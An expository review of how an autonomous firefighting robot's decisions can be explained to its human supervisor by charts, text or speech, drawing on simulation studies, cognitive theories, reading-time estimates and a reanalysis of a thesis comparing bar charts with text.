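# Visual and Textual Explanations of an Autonomous Agent's Actions to Its Human Supervisor

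## Supervising an agent and the forms an explanation can take

Robots, vehicles and computer programs increasingly choose their own actions while a person supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. To step in at the right moment, the supervisor needs some understanding of why the machine is doing what it does. Designers can present the reasons in a picture, such as a bar chart, a highlighted image or a decision tree, or in words. Only experiments can settle which helps the supervisor more, but Verhagen (2026) reports in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* that under 1 percent of explainable AI studies test explanations on people.

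In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) built a simulation for 72 participants, modelled on the Rotterdam fire brigade and its firefighting robot. A robot searching a burning office building finds a critically injured victim whom only firefighters can bring out. They could die in the rescue, but without it the victim may die. The robot rates the decision as too morally sensitive to make alone and passes it to a person at a screen, with a short message and a small chart. The building will stand for another 40 minutes, but each simulated minute lasts six seconds, so the person has seconds to accept the decision or return it to the robot. Firefighters still steer the real robot by remote control. According to Verhagen, the brigade would like to move beyond that because steering gets harder in poor visibility and adds to an already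 heavy workload.

The robot is an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out actions by itself; the word also covers vehicles, game players and software. Its *policy* is the rule, programmed or learned, by which it picks an action in each situation. One piece of the simulated robot's policy is short enough to write out. To settle who should make the rescue decision, the robot predicts the moral sensitivity M of the situation on a scale from 0 to 6:

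M = 6.47 − 0.050·R − 1.91·T − 0.48·D

R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the threshold and a distant fire source, M is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. Participants worked with two robots. One handed over every decision with M above 3.5, so it would have left this one to the person. The other handed over only those above 5.0, so it would have made this decision itself. A learned policy may have millions of numbers, while this formula has four. No explanation can show millions of numbers, so somebody has to choose what to leave out.

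The *supervisor* watches the agent on a screen and can approve, correct or override it. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) distinguishes three arrangements. A human in the loop approves everything the robot does, a human on the loop monitors the robot and intervenes when necessary, and a human off the loop has no part in the operation. A supervisor on the loop needs the most from an explanation, because they have to notice unprompted that something needs attention.

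Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defines *explanation* broadly as any information that helps a user understand an AI model. Verhagen limits the term to clarifying information and calls merely disclosing it transparency. The broader definition suits a comparison of pictures and words better, since either can present a status report as easily as a reason.

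### Content, form and timing

The designer of an explanation chooses its content, its medium, and when it appears. Studies often vary more than one of these at once.

An explanation's content can be the agent's status, its reasons, or the consequences of a decision. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) varied the content of chat messages from a virtual rescue robot named RescueBot. One version reported only the robot's status, for example that it was moving to a certain area. Another added the reason, for example that this was the closest unsearched area. Every message was text, so the form did not change. In the firefighting simulation, one group of participants saw *feature contributions*, which are numbers showing how much each input (the temperature, the minutes to collapse) raised or lowered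 the sensitivity score. Another group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The designers made the two displays look as alike as they could, but the people who saw consequences still took more decisions away from the robot.

The form, or modality, of an explanation is the medium that conveys its content. Its timing can be constant, triggered by an event, or on demand. The handover message in the burning building is triggered by an event. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, a Delft study with 40 participants, compared a group that had the robot's visual explanations on screen throughout with a group that saw them only on demand.

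An adaptive version of RescueBot shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of these choices. It gave most of its reasons only once, and when fewer than five minutes remained, it sent only the most important messages. Participants left more of the rescues to this version than to the status-only one, but the experiment cannot establish whether the reasons or the reduced messaging near the end made the difference.

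### Graphics, written words and speech

Graphics include charts, maps, highlights, trees, diagrams, screenshots and video. Words can be spoken or written, and written text can follow a fixed template or be freely generated. A physical robot can also point at things. These forms are often combined, and nearly every graphic includes some words, because a bar chart without labels explains very little.

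In this literature, "visual" explanations are graphics and "textual" explanations are written words, even if the words are coloured or bold. The usual name for the comparison, "visual versus textual", is a little misleading because supervisors have to look at written text too. Only speech leaves their eyes free, and while they read a message they are not looking at the map or the camera picture.

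*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 articles with user studies, 85 of which described the design of their explanations. Many combined two forms, most often graphics and text. Three used video, and only one, which used smart glasses, included speech. The form depended largely on the type of interface. Dashboards relied on charts, decision paths and *saliency maps* (image overlays that mark the regions with the most influence on a model's output), while chatbots and pop-up messages used only text.

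The mix of explanation forms is different among robots and other agents with a real or simulated body. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers from 2009 to 2019. Written text appeared in 12 of them, expressive movement in 10, imagery in 6 and speech in 5, and some papers used several. These counts reflect what designers chose to build before today's language models, and they are not evidence of what works. Very few studies had compared words with other forms, and the existing comparisons between cues often found no significant difference.

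### What the experiments measure

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening (perception), what it means (comprehension) and what will happen next (projection). Asking people how aware they feel is a poor way to measure it, since they rarely know what they have missed. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter instead freezes the task partway through and asks questions with checkable answers. In the firefighting simulation, where the robot was named Brutus or Titus, Verhagen and colleagues froze each task twice and asked eight questions each time. For perception, they asked which victim Brutus had found in office 01. For comprehension, they asked when Brutus hands over the decision to send in firefighters. The right answer is "when the predicted sensitivity is above its threshold", and a tempting wrong answer is "when the temperature is high".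 For projection, they asked what Brutus would do next. The test can detect effects of an explanation's content. When the task made people depend heavily on RescueBot, those who were given reasons answered 71 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 56 percent for those whose robot wrote only to ask for help.

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the agent's next action after seeing explanations. A proper test gives the participant a new case and asks what the agent will do. For example, it could ask whether the more autonomous robot will hand over the decision when a victim is critically injured, 20 minutes remain before collapse, the temperature is above the threshold and the fire source is distant. (It will, since M is 5.47.) Researchers seldom measure simulatability, which accounted for two of the 126 measurements of explainability that Zhang and colleagues counted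 in their survey. One sample item in their list asks participants to rate whether they believe they could give an explanation similar to the agent's, which measures confidence more than prediction.

Testing error detection requires an agent that sometimes errs. Verhagen and colleagues proposed scoring it with signal detection theory, a standard way of counting right and wrong alarms. When the robot keeps a decision it should have handed over, the supervisor scores a hit by taking it back and a miss by letting it pass. When the robot was right to keep the decision, taking it back is a false alarm and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. The hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses, and the false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections. An experiment needs both rates, because a supervisor who takes back every decision has a perfect hit rate. It also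 needs a standard for when the robot should hand over a decision, and moral decisions have no given right answer. The firefighting simulation used a sensitivity of 4.2 as its cutoff, the point at which survey respondents, on average, stopped feeling comfortable with a robot deciding.

*Over-reliance* is accepting the agent's action or advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Experimenters more often observe both than ask about them. For example, they check whether the supervisor goes along when the robot proposes sending firefighters into a room that is too hot. Relying more on an agent is not necessarily over-reliance. RescueBot carried out more of the rescues when it gave reasons than when it gave none, but the experimenters had not built errors into it, so leaving work to it may have been sensible.

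Researchers usually measure *workload*, the mental effort a task demands, with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Its six items cover mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration, each rated on a scale up to 100. A typical item is "How mentally demanding was the task?" Researchers can measure speed with just a clock, and it belongs with the other measures because every explanation takes time to absorb. In the review by Wallkötter and colleagues, about half the studies that looked at efficiency found a gain from explanations and the other half found no difference. The reviewers suspect that the time people spend absorbing the extra information cancels the benefit.

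In trust questionnaires, people rate the agent on words such as "reliable" or "ethical", using a scale from 0 to 7 in the firefighting simulation. A typical satisfaction item is "I was satisfied with the explanations." Both kinds of rating are easy to collect, which may be part of their appeal. Wallkötter and colleagues encountered trust more often than any other measure. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) found in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* that only performance got more attention than trust in 104 more recent studies of human-AI teams.

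Neither trust nor satisfaction measures understanding. In the firefighting simulation, one robot handed 71 percent of decisions to the person and the other handed over 19 percent, yet only 53 percent of participants noticed a difference. The same participants trusted both robots highly, with average scores between 5.4 and 5.9 out of 7. In the RescueBot data, situation awareness predicted how well the team did and trust did not, though this is a correlation, and attentive people may simply be better at rescuing victims. An explanation that raises trust in a faulty robot without exposing the fault leaves the supervisor worse off. Satisfaction can also mislead, since a person can like a chart and misread it.

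### Holding the content fixed

Suppose one group sees a bar chart with the contributions of all the features, and another group reads a sentence that names only the largest. If the chart group then predicts the agent's actions better, the chart may have helped, or the group may just have had more information. A *content-matched comparison* rules out the second possibility by giving both groups the same information in different forms. The timing of the explanations and the agent's behaviour also have to be the same for both groups, because differences in either could affect the predictions.

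The firefighting simulation contains a confounded comparison of this kind, though it was designed to test the content of explanations rather than their form. The baseline group got a text message with no picture. The group that saw consequences got the same message plus an image and a sentence introducing it, and overrode the robot more often. Taken alone, that difference could come from the image or from what it showed. But the feature-contribution group also saw an image, which looked much the same, and agreed with the robot about as often as the baseline group. So the difference probably came from showing the consequences, and the mere presence of a picture probably had little effect, at least in this sample of 72 people split into three groups.

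A direct test of an explanation's form presents the same information in different media. Pietroianu (2024) did this in *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, a bachelor's thesis that shares its main title with the on-demand study. One group saw a bar chart and the other read text, but the thesis did not directly test understanding.

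## What a picture and a sentence can each convey

A bar chart and a paragraph can contain the same facts but take very different amounts of effort to understand. Much depends on the facts, since some are easy to draw but tedious to write out, while others can be stated in a few words but are nearly impossible to draw.

In the burning office building example, a floor plan can show the supervisor every position at once, with a dot for the robot, a cross for each victim and shading for the searched rooms. A written description needs about a sentence per room, and the reader still has to picture the layout. Graphics show quantities nearly as well. People can compare two bars by eye, and a line graph shows whether the temperature has risen slowly over five minutes or jumped in the last minute.

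Words are better than pictures at conveying what did not happen or has not happened yet. The robot can report "There is no victim in office 03" in seven words. On the floor plan, an empty room could mean that the robot found nobody there or that it has not looked. A designer can add a symbol for "searched and empty", but the supervisor then has to learn it, probably from a written legend. Conditions ("if the temperature drops, the robot will go back in"), purposes and causes are also hard to draw. A map can include a route the robot rejected, perhaps as a dotted line, but the reason for rejecting it has to go in a caption. Moral reasons are the hardest to draw. A bar chart cannot express the argument that two firefighters should not risk their lives for someone who will probably die anyway.

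A sentence can also be vague where the robot's knowledge is vague. "The victim is somewhere near the stairs" gives only a rough location, whereas a cross on a map has to mark a particular spot, and a supervisor may well send people there.

All this is more or less common sense. Three theories from psychology and human factors go further. They aren't about explaining AI, but each leads to a prediction about the supervisor.

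### Why diagrams save search

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in one from the other. Computational equivalence also requires that whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A chart and a paragraph with matched content are informationally equivalent, so an experiment comparing them tests whether they are also computationally equivalent.

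As Larkin and Simon define them, sentences form a single sequence, while a diagram stores information by its location on a plane. The person using either one has to search for the relevant items, recognise that a rule applies to them, and draw the inference. Larkin and Simon argue that the form of the representation greatly affects search and recognition but has little effect on inference.

Larkin and Simon's simplest example is a pulley problem. Two weights hang from an arrangement of three pulleys and several ropes, and the task is to find the ratio of the weights when everything balances. The solution takes seven short inferences, whether the problem is presented in sentences or in a diagram. Larkin and Simon turned the problem into a list of statements, such as which weight hangs from which rope, and found that a solver working through the list in order would have to inspect 138 entries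 in total. In the diagram, each rope leads to the next relevant part, so the solver never has more than two neighbouring places to look, and a wrong choice fails immediately.

The first inference accounts for 25 of those 138 inspections. It holds only if the weight hangs from a single rope, and a person working from a list has to go through the entire list to confirm that there is no other rope. On the drawing, they look at the weight and see one rope. Words can easily state that something is absent, but a picture makes the absence easy to check, provided that the picture is complete.

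Recognition matters more in Larkin and Simon's geometry example, where two lines cross between a pair of parallel lines. The text of the problem doesn't mention the resulting angles, so a reader has to derive them, while anyone who draws the figure can see them. Similarly, if the fire lies between the crew and the nearest exit, the supervisor can see that on the map even if nobody wrote it down. Diagrams can have this advantage even when the subject isn't spatial. Larkin and Simon also discuss supply and demand curves, on which a reader can see that a tax raises the price by less than the tax itself.

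The figure of 138 applies to a simple model of a solver, but real readers skim, remember and skip. Larkin and Simon also note that a list of sentences can preserve temporal or logical order, which matters when an agent's reasons form a chain. Their most important qualification is that diagrams help only people who know how to use them. A chess expert sees a column of empty squares running towards the opponent's side as an open file, while a beginner sees only separate empty squares. A supervisor with an unfamiliar chart has the same difficulty as the beginner.

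The advantage of a picture should therefore grow with the number of facts the supervisor has to combine. A supervisor deciding where to send a crew needs a map, because the decision depends on where the victims, the fire and the exits are. A message that the robot is waiting for permission to enter office 03 leaves almost nothing to search for, so a picture would save little effort.

### Matching the display to the task

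Iris Vessey published her theory of cognitive fit in 1991 to explain conflicting results in research on graphs and tables. *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach* (Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen, 1998) explains that, in her theory, a person solving a problem builds a mental representation from both the display and the task. Graphs emphasise relations among data and call for perceptual processes, while tables emphasise separate values and call for analytical ones. When the task needs the same kind of process as the display, there is fit, and "there will be no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted on TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* page). Otherwise, the person has to convert one into the other, which takes time and reduces accuracy.

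Christiaens and colleagues reduced this to four elementary tasks and applied them to quality control at a chemical company. Reading a single value or comparing two values calls for a table, while reading a trend or comparing trends calls for a graph. A laboratory deciding whether to accept a delivery should have a table, because it compares the delivery's quality with a standard. A laboratory deciding whether to renegotiate with an erratic supplier should have a graph, because it needs to see quality over time. Matching decisions to tasks was harder than they expected because real decisions often mix several tasks.

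A supervisor's questions divide in the same way. A supervisor who wants to know whether the predicted moral sensitivity is above the robot's limit has to compare two values, so plain numbers should do well. Judging whether the building is heating up fast enough to make the next ten minutes dangerous means assessing a trend. The theory therefore does not favour pictures or words for supervisors in general. Christiaens and colleagues add a finding from decision research that people often ignore information they would have to convert before using it, which should concern anyone designing a display.

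In the original experiment, reported in *Cognitive Fit* (Vessey and Galletta, 1991), 128 MBA students did markedly better on tasks about exact values when the display matched the task. Urbaczewski and Koivisto repeated the experiment on a mobile device in *The Importance of Cognitive Fit in Mobile Information Systems*, with about the same results. When they added other common tasks, though, a crowded screen and difficulty entering text mattered much more than fit. *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* extended the theory of cognitive fit to maps. When the task depended on which areas were next to each other, people with a map decided faster and more accurately than people with a table. When it didn't, people with a map were still faster but less accurate.

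None of these experiments compared a picture with a sentence. Like text, a table gives exact values, but it arranges them in rows and columns, so it is closer to a diagram by Larkin and Simon's definition. Cognitive fit may well extend to prose, and the extension seems natural for exact values, but evidence about tables cannot establish it.

### Two streams through one sense

Both theories imagine a person with one display and one problem. A supervisor usually has something else to do at the same time, such as watching a camera picture or talking to a crew. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, describes a theory built for that situation. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources, which he divides along four lines:

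- the stage of processing, with perceiving and thinking on one side and choosing and carrying out an action on the other
- the code, spatial or verbal
- the sense, sight or hearing
- within sight, focal vision (for reading and recognising things) or ambient vision (for orientation and movement)

A simple version of the model puts numbers on this. Each task gets 0 for demand if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair then gets one point for each of the four lines on which both tasks use the same resource. The sum runs from 0 to 8, and a higher score means more interference. Scoring the firefighting supervisor this way, for the overlap alone, gives a rough illustration:

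| Form of the explanation | Overlap with watching the camera | Overlap with listening to the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 4 | 1 |
| Written text | 3 | 2 |
| Speech | 1 | 3 |

A map is the worst choice while the supervisor is watching the camera, because it also requires vision and spatial thinking, and speech is the best. The order reverses when the supervisor is listening to the radio. Written text falls between the two in both cases. It doesn't compete with the radio for hearing, but it does compete for language processing, as Wickens notes about reading while listening to speech.

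The demand scores can change the result. If watching the camera is difficult (2) and the explanation is easy to take in (1), the totals are 7 for the map and 6 for the text. If practice has made reading the map automatic (0), its total falls to 6, the same as the text's.

Wickens reports a test of the model in a driving simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and a second task presented by ear, on a head-up display or on a display lower in the car. Across the nine combinations, the model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well drivers responded to hazards and 92 percent of the variation in the second task. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers prioritized it over everything else. The model's predictions are also relative, so it can rank two interfaces but cannot establish that either is safe. It matters mainly when the combined tasks exceed what the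 person can handle, so a supervisor with attention to spare should manage with any of the three presentations.

### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose the supervisor is watching the robot by camera and wants to know why it turned into a particular corridor. The answer depends on where things are, so Larkin and Simon's account and cognitive fit both support using a map. Wickens's scoring, however, ranks speech first and the map last.

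The theories measure different things, which removes some of the conflict between them. Larkin and Simon, and also Vessey, consider the effort of getting an answer from a display, while Wickens considers what happens to the other task in the meantime. A supervisor who can stop and look should have the map, but hearing the reason is better for one who cannot look away from the camera. Supervisors probably spend much of their time between those extremes, where the theories provide no way to weigh seconds saved in searching against seconds spent looking away from the camera.

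According to Christiaens and colleagues, researchers have found that people under time pressure tend to prefer displays that suit the task less well, and lose accuracy as a result. Speier, who studied interruptions to decision making, expected people under stress to rely on whatever perceptual cues were available. Graphs might then beat tables for some tasks, even when they fit the task poorly. Both accounts imply that cognitive fit is a weaker guide to choosing a display under stress, when a supervisor most needs guidance. They differ on whether a quick look at a graph is a sensible adaptation or a mistake.

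### A ten-second explanation

The firefighting robot might display this 40-word message: "The decision to send in firefighters is yours, because its predicted moral sensitivity is 4.5 and the robot's limit is 3.5. The temperature is above the safety threshold, the fire source is distant, and 40 minutes remain before possible collapse."

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that rate the message takes

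40 ÷ 238 × 60 ≈ 10 seconds.

Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so this message would take them about 8 to 14 seconds. A minute in the firefighting simulation lasts six seconds, so by the time the average reader finished, the count of 40 minutes would be out of date by more than one and a half simulated minutes.

A supervisor with three seconds to decide can read about 12 words, roughly "Your decision: too hot for firefighters, and sensitivity is above the limit." That leaves out both sensitivity figures, the location of the fire and the time to collapse. Read aloud at Brysbaert's average of 183 words a minute, the full message would last 13 seconds. Designers could speed up the recording, and *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute. At that speed the message would still take almost nine seconds, and a listener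 cannot skip to the important part.

A chart seems much quicker to read. When people read text, their eyes rest on each spot for about 200 to 250 milliseconds, which allows four or five stops a second. If a chart with a few bars and a line marking the limit takes four to eight such stops, a practised viewer could read it in one or two seconds.

But the estimate for the chart assumes that the reader has already learned what the bars stand for and which direction is bad, and that learning may take minutes. A newcomer also has to read the labels, and four labels of two words each would add another two seconds. Someone who has looked at a chart for two seconds also may not have understood it.

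The ten-second estimate for text leaves out several things. Older adults and people reading in a second language are slower than average, and tired or frightened people may be as well. But a supervisor who has seen the same message ten times only scans it for the number that has changed, which takes a fraction of the ten seconds. For both pictures and text, the calculation also omits the time it takes to look away from the camera, find one's place again afterwards, and decide. The ten seconds are therefore best taken as the time needed to read an unfamiliar message in full, and as a reason not to show one for the first time in an emergency.

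### Moving an explanation to another sense

*XAIR* (Xu, Todi and colleagues, 2023) turned similar considerations into design guidelines for augmented reality glasses, which overlay information on the wearer's view. By default, an explanation should use the same sense as the AI output it explains, but it should use another when that sense is overloaded. For example, a driver who sees a suggested detour on the display should hear the reason for it. The glasses should also wait for the wearer to ask for an explanation, unless the wearer has attention to spare and also is surprised, faces something unfamiliar, or is dealing with an uncertain model.

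The rule about switching senses is consistent with Wickens. Although turning text into speech frees the eyes, it still occupies the verbal code, so it would not help much when the supervisor is already on the radio.

For explanations that wearers look at, Xu and colleagues recommend using mainly text, with graphics only where they are easy to understand. The experts they consulted thought that text takes up less space, can express every type of explanation and causes relatively little mental load. The claim about mental load is hard to reconcile with Larkin and Simon, except perhaps for short messages. The guidelines draw on published research, workshops with 12 experts and a survey of 506 people about their preferences. In that survey, people imagining a visually busy scene such as driving preferred audio to visual explanations by 40 percent. No respondent had to make a decision under time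 pressure, so the guidelines are a reasonable starting point for supervision but not evidence that following them would improve it.

### How text is produced, and whether it is true

Everything so far assumes that the explanation is accurate. An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. How designers generate the text affects how likely it is to be faithful.

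The older method is a template, a sentence with gaps that a program fills from the agent's state. In the firefighting message above, the gaps would be the sensitivity, the limit and the readings. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) traces this kind of explanation to the 1970s and 1980s, when the first explainable systems put their internal goals and strategies into words. Those systems followed explicit rules, so the rule that produced an action could also be used to explain it. Templates are predictable and easy to scan, but their author has to foresee every situation.

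A template can also be wrong. Suppose its author had written that the robot hands over the decision "because the temperature is too high". This would be correct with 40 minutes left and a distant fire, when the sensitivity is 4.47. A temperature below the safety threshold would lower it to 2.56, under the robot's limit of 3.5, and the robot would keep the decision. With 10 minutes left, the sensitivity is 5.97, and a safe temperature would lower it only to 4.06, so the robot would still hand over the decision. A supervisor who believed the sentence would wrongly expect the robot to make the decision itself once the room cooled.

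A language model can write an explanation without a template. It can work from a log of the agent's readings and actions, adapt the wording to the reader and answer questions that no designer anticipated. Because it draws on patterns in an enormous amount of human writing, it is very good at producing the sort of reasons people give, but this does not guarantee that the reason it gives is the real cause. In the 10-minute case, "the temperature is too high" is what a sensible person might write, and it sounds just as plausible even though it is irrelevant to the outcome. The same doubt applies when the language model is itself the agent, even though it may seem uniquely placed to know its own reasons.

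Fluency makes the problem worse because readers expect an explanation to follow the norms of ordinary conversation. Mueller and colleagues cite Paul Grice's maxims, by which people expect a speaker to give relevant information, and enough of it. If a sentence names only the temperature, a reader will conclude that the temperature decided the action. One can test this by changing the temperature reading, running the policy again and seeing whether the action changes. This takes one line of arithmetic for the firefighting robot, but may take many runs for a learned policy. The designers can do those runs in advance, when they have more than the supervisor's three seconds.

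Pictures can be unfaithful as well. Ma describes a common way to explain a complex model by training a simpler one, such as a decision tree, to approximate its behaviour and showing people that instead. Where the approximation is poor, a drawing of the simpler model is as false as an invented sentence, and it may look more like a measurement.

Even an accurate highlight shows only where the important thing is, not why it mattered. If an overlay on the camera picture marks a doorway, the robot may have treated the doorway as an exit, an obstacle or a source of smoke. The supervisor will probably assume whichever reason seems most sensible, and may not notice having done so. One of the sample designs by Xu and colleagues uses text to give the reason. In a reminder to fertilise a house plant, the glasses circle the abnormal spots on the leaves, and a line of text adds that such spots indicate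 a fungal or bacterial infection. Without the text, the owner might just as easily think insects had caused the spots.

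## A firefighting robot explained by bar chart or by text

Pietroianu compared a bar chart with matching text in the Delft firefighting simulation, isolating the form of an explanation more directly than most experiments with a supervised agent. The results leaned towards text, and Pietroianu concluded that written explanations can improve both trust and supervision. The data do not support so strong a conclusion, partly because of how the groups were formed and partly because of what the explanation covered.

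### The burning office

The supervisor sees an office floor from above, with 14 offices and a safe zone where the robot drops off the people it rescues. Pietroianu placed 11 victims in the building. The robot can carry mildly injured people (in yellow) out alone, but critically injured people (in red) need a firefighter. Victims and fires appear on the map only after the robot searches their office. The building collapses after 150 simulated minutes (15 minutes of real time).

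The supervisor sees six readings above a chat window: the time to collapse, the temperature relative to a safety threshold, the number of victims, the smoke's speed, whether the robot has found the source of the fire, and how far the victim is from that source. The robot reports in the chat window, and the supervisor answers there with buttons.

Four kinds of decision come up, and the robot has a separate formula for the moral sensitivity of each. To build the formulas, Verhagen and colleagues asked expert firefighters which features mattered most, then had 54 people rate how morally sensitive they found different versions of each situation. Regressions on 1,153 data points gave the following, where R is the number of minutes before collapse:

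| Decision | Predicted moral sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | 0.37 + 0.002·R, plus 3.74 if the number of victims is unknown, 4.63 if there is one, 4.65 if there are several; plus 0.39 if the fire source is unknown |
| Extinguish the fire in an office first, or evacuate the victim first | 2.20 + 0.31 per victim, plus 1.73 if the fire source is unknown; minus 0.41 if the smoke spreads at normal speed, 2.22 if slowly |
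| Send in firefighters to find the fire source | 3.58 − 0.020·R, plus 2.27 if the number of victims is unclear, 3.76 if there is one, 3.26 if there are several; minus 0.61 if the temperature is above the threshold, 1.48 if below |
| Send in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim | 6.47 − 0.050·R, minus 1.91 if the temperature is below the threshold; minus 0.48 if the victim is close to the fire source |

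These formulas summarise the opinions of 54 people, and some details are hard to defend on principle. For example, sending firefighters to look for the fire source scores higher when there is one victim in the building than when there are several.

When the robot must choose between searching and firefighting, the score depends almost entirely on the victims. If the robot knows of even one, the score is above 5.0, and both robots in the 2025 experiment hand over the decision. If nobody is inside, the score cannot exceed 1.1, and both robots keep the decision. If the number is unknown, the score is between 4.1 and 4.8, so the robot with the limit of 3.5 hands over the decision and the robot with the limit of 5.0 keeps it. One clause about the victims would explain who makes this decision in every case, while a chart would mostly show one long bar. A chart suits the rescue decision better because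 time and temperature both matter.

Pandeva (2024) quotes the robot's messages in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*. When the robot hands over a rescue decision, it names the victim and the office, asks whether a firefighter should go in or whether that is too dangerous, and gives the predicted sensitivity. It adds, "Take as much time as you need." The time pressure therefore seems to come from the limit for the whole building rather than a deadline for each decision. The pressure was moderate, as most participants in the 2025 experiment rescued every victim, usually with about 6 percent of the time left.

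### One rescue decision in numbers

Suppose the robot finds a critically injured woman with 50 minutes left. The temperature has just passed the safety threshold, as it does in the simulation at about that point, and the fire source is far from her. The rescue formula gives

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 50 = 3.97.

A robot with a limit of 3.5 hands this decision to the supervisor, while a robot with a limit of 5.0 makes it alone. If the supervisor took the decision back from the more autonomous robot, the experimenters would count that as a false alarm, because the score is below the 4.2 cutoff.

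To divide the 3.97 among the features, Verhagen and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a common method for calculating feature contributions. It starts from the average prediction, or baseline, and works out how far each feature of the present situation moves the prediction away from that. In general this means averaging a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. For a formula that only adds up its terms, and features that vary independently, the calculation reduces to

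contribution = coefficient × (actual value − average value).

Assume for illustration that the average time left is 75 minutes, that the temperature is below the threshold half of the time, and that half of the victims are close to the fire source. The baseline is then 6.47 − 3.75 − 0.955 − 0.24 = 1.525, and the contributions are

- time: −0.050 × (50 − 75) = +1.25
- temperature: −1.91 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.955
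- distance: −0.48 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.24

Together with the baseline they add up to 3.97 again. (In the simulation the temperature depends partly on the clock, so the robot's own numbers would come out somewhat differently.) As a bar chart, with one block for roughly every 0.1:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Average situation | ███████████████ | 1.525 |
| 50 minutes left | █████████████ | +1.25 |
| Temperature above threshold | ██████████ | +0.955 |
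| Fire source far away | ██ | +0.24 |

The text version reads, "The predicted moral sensitivity is 3.97. The average situation scores 1.525, the 50 minutes left before collapse add 1.25, the high temperature adds 0.955 and the large distance from the fire source adds 0.24." An average reader takes almost nine seconds to read it. It contains every number in the chart, so the two have the same content.

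They are also easy to misread in the same way. The 0.955 for temperature is the difference from an average situation, but a supervisor may well read it as how far the score would fall if the building cooled. If the temperature dropped below the threshold, the score would fall by 1.91, twice the length of the bar. With 30 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant fire, the score is 4.97. A supervisor who subtracts 0.955 gets about 4.0, which is above 3.5, and expects the less autonomous robot to keep handing over the decision once the building cools. The score would in fact be 3.06, so the robot would decide for itself.

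The bars also depend on the choice of average. If the average time left were 100 minutes, the bar for time would double to 2.5 and the baseline would shrink to 0.275, even though the fire was the same.

A more serious limitation is that the contributions explain who should make the decision but help little in making it. The supervisor needs to know whether a firefighter can go in safely. In the simulation, one can if the temperature is not above the threshold or if the robot has already put out at least one of the large fires that produce a smoke plume. The formula doesn't include smoke plumes, so when the temperature is above the threshold, neither the chart nor the sentence shows whether it is safe to go in.

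### Twenty people with bars and twenty with text

Pietroianu recruited 40 people, 35 of them under 24. Each supervised a robot named Brutus through one fire, half with the bar chart and half with the text. The tutorial included neither, so participants first saw the chart or the text during the rescue. That probably put the chart at a disadvantage, because people have to learn what the bars mean. They had about 13 decisions in which to learn this, judging from the reported counts.

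Afterwards, participants rated the robot on eight terms for capacity trust, such as "capable" and "skilled", and eight for moral trust, such as "sincere" and "has integrity". The software counted interventions, which were the times the supervisor changed the robot's choice of who should make a decision.

Pietroianu reported means and standard deviations for these outcomes but did not test the differences for significance. The published figures are enough to do it. For capacity trust, the standard deviations were 0.74 with bars and 0.64 with text, so the standard error of the difference is

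√(0.74²/20 + 0.64²/20) ≈ 0.22,

and the 95 percent interval is 0.52 ± 2.02 × 0.22, or about 0.08 to 0.96. The intervals below all come from this calculation and not from the thesis:

| Measure | Bars | Text | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust (0 to 7) | 5.37 | 5.89 | 0.52 | 0.08 to 0.96 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.73 | 0.68 | −0.35 to 1.71 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 4.08 | 0.19 | −0.22 to 0.60 |
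| Interventions per person | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.30 | −0.52 to 1.12 |
| Share of allocations changed | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |

Before correction for multiple comparisons, the two groups differ significantly only in capacity trust. The p-value is about 0.02, which would be decent evidence if capacity trust were the only outcome. But it is the lowest of five p-values, and the Bonferroni correction for five comparisons requires 0.01. The text group intervened 22 times in total and the bar chart group 16 times. The p-value for interventions is about 0.46, so a gap at least this large would occur nearly half the time even if the form of explanation made no difference. More than half of each group never intervened.

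The gap in moral trust looks larger, but a few people account for much of it. The median was slightly higher with bars (6.00) than with text (5.94), although the thesis describes the text median as higher. At least one person in the bar group gave the robot a moral trust rating of 0, and leaving out that rating would raise the group's mean from 5.05 to 5.32.

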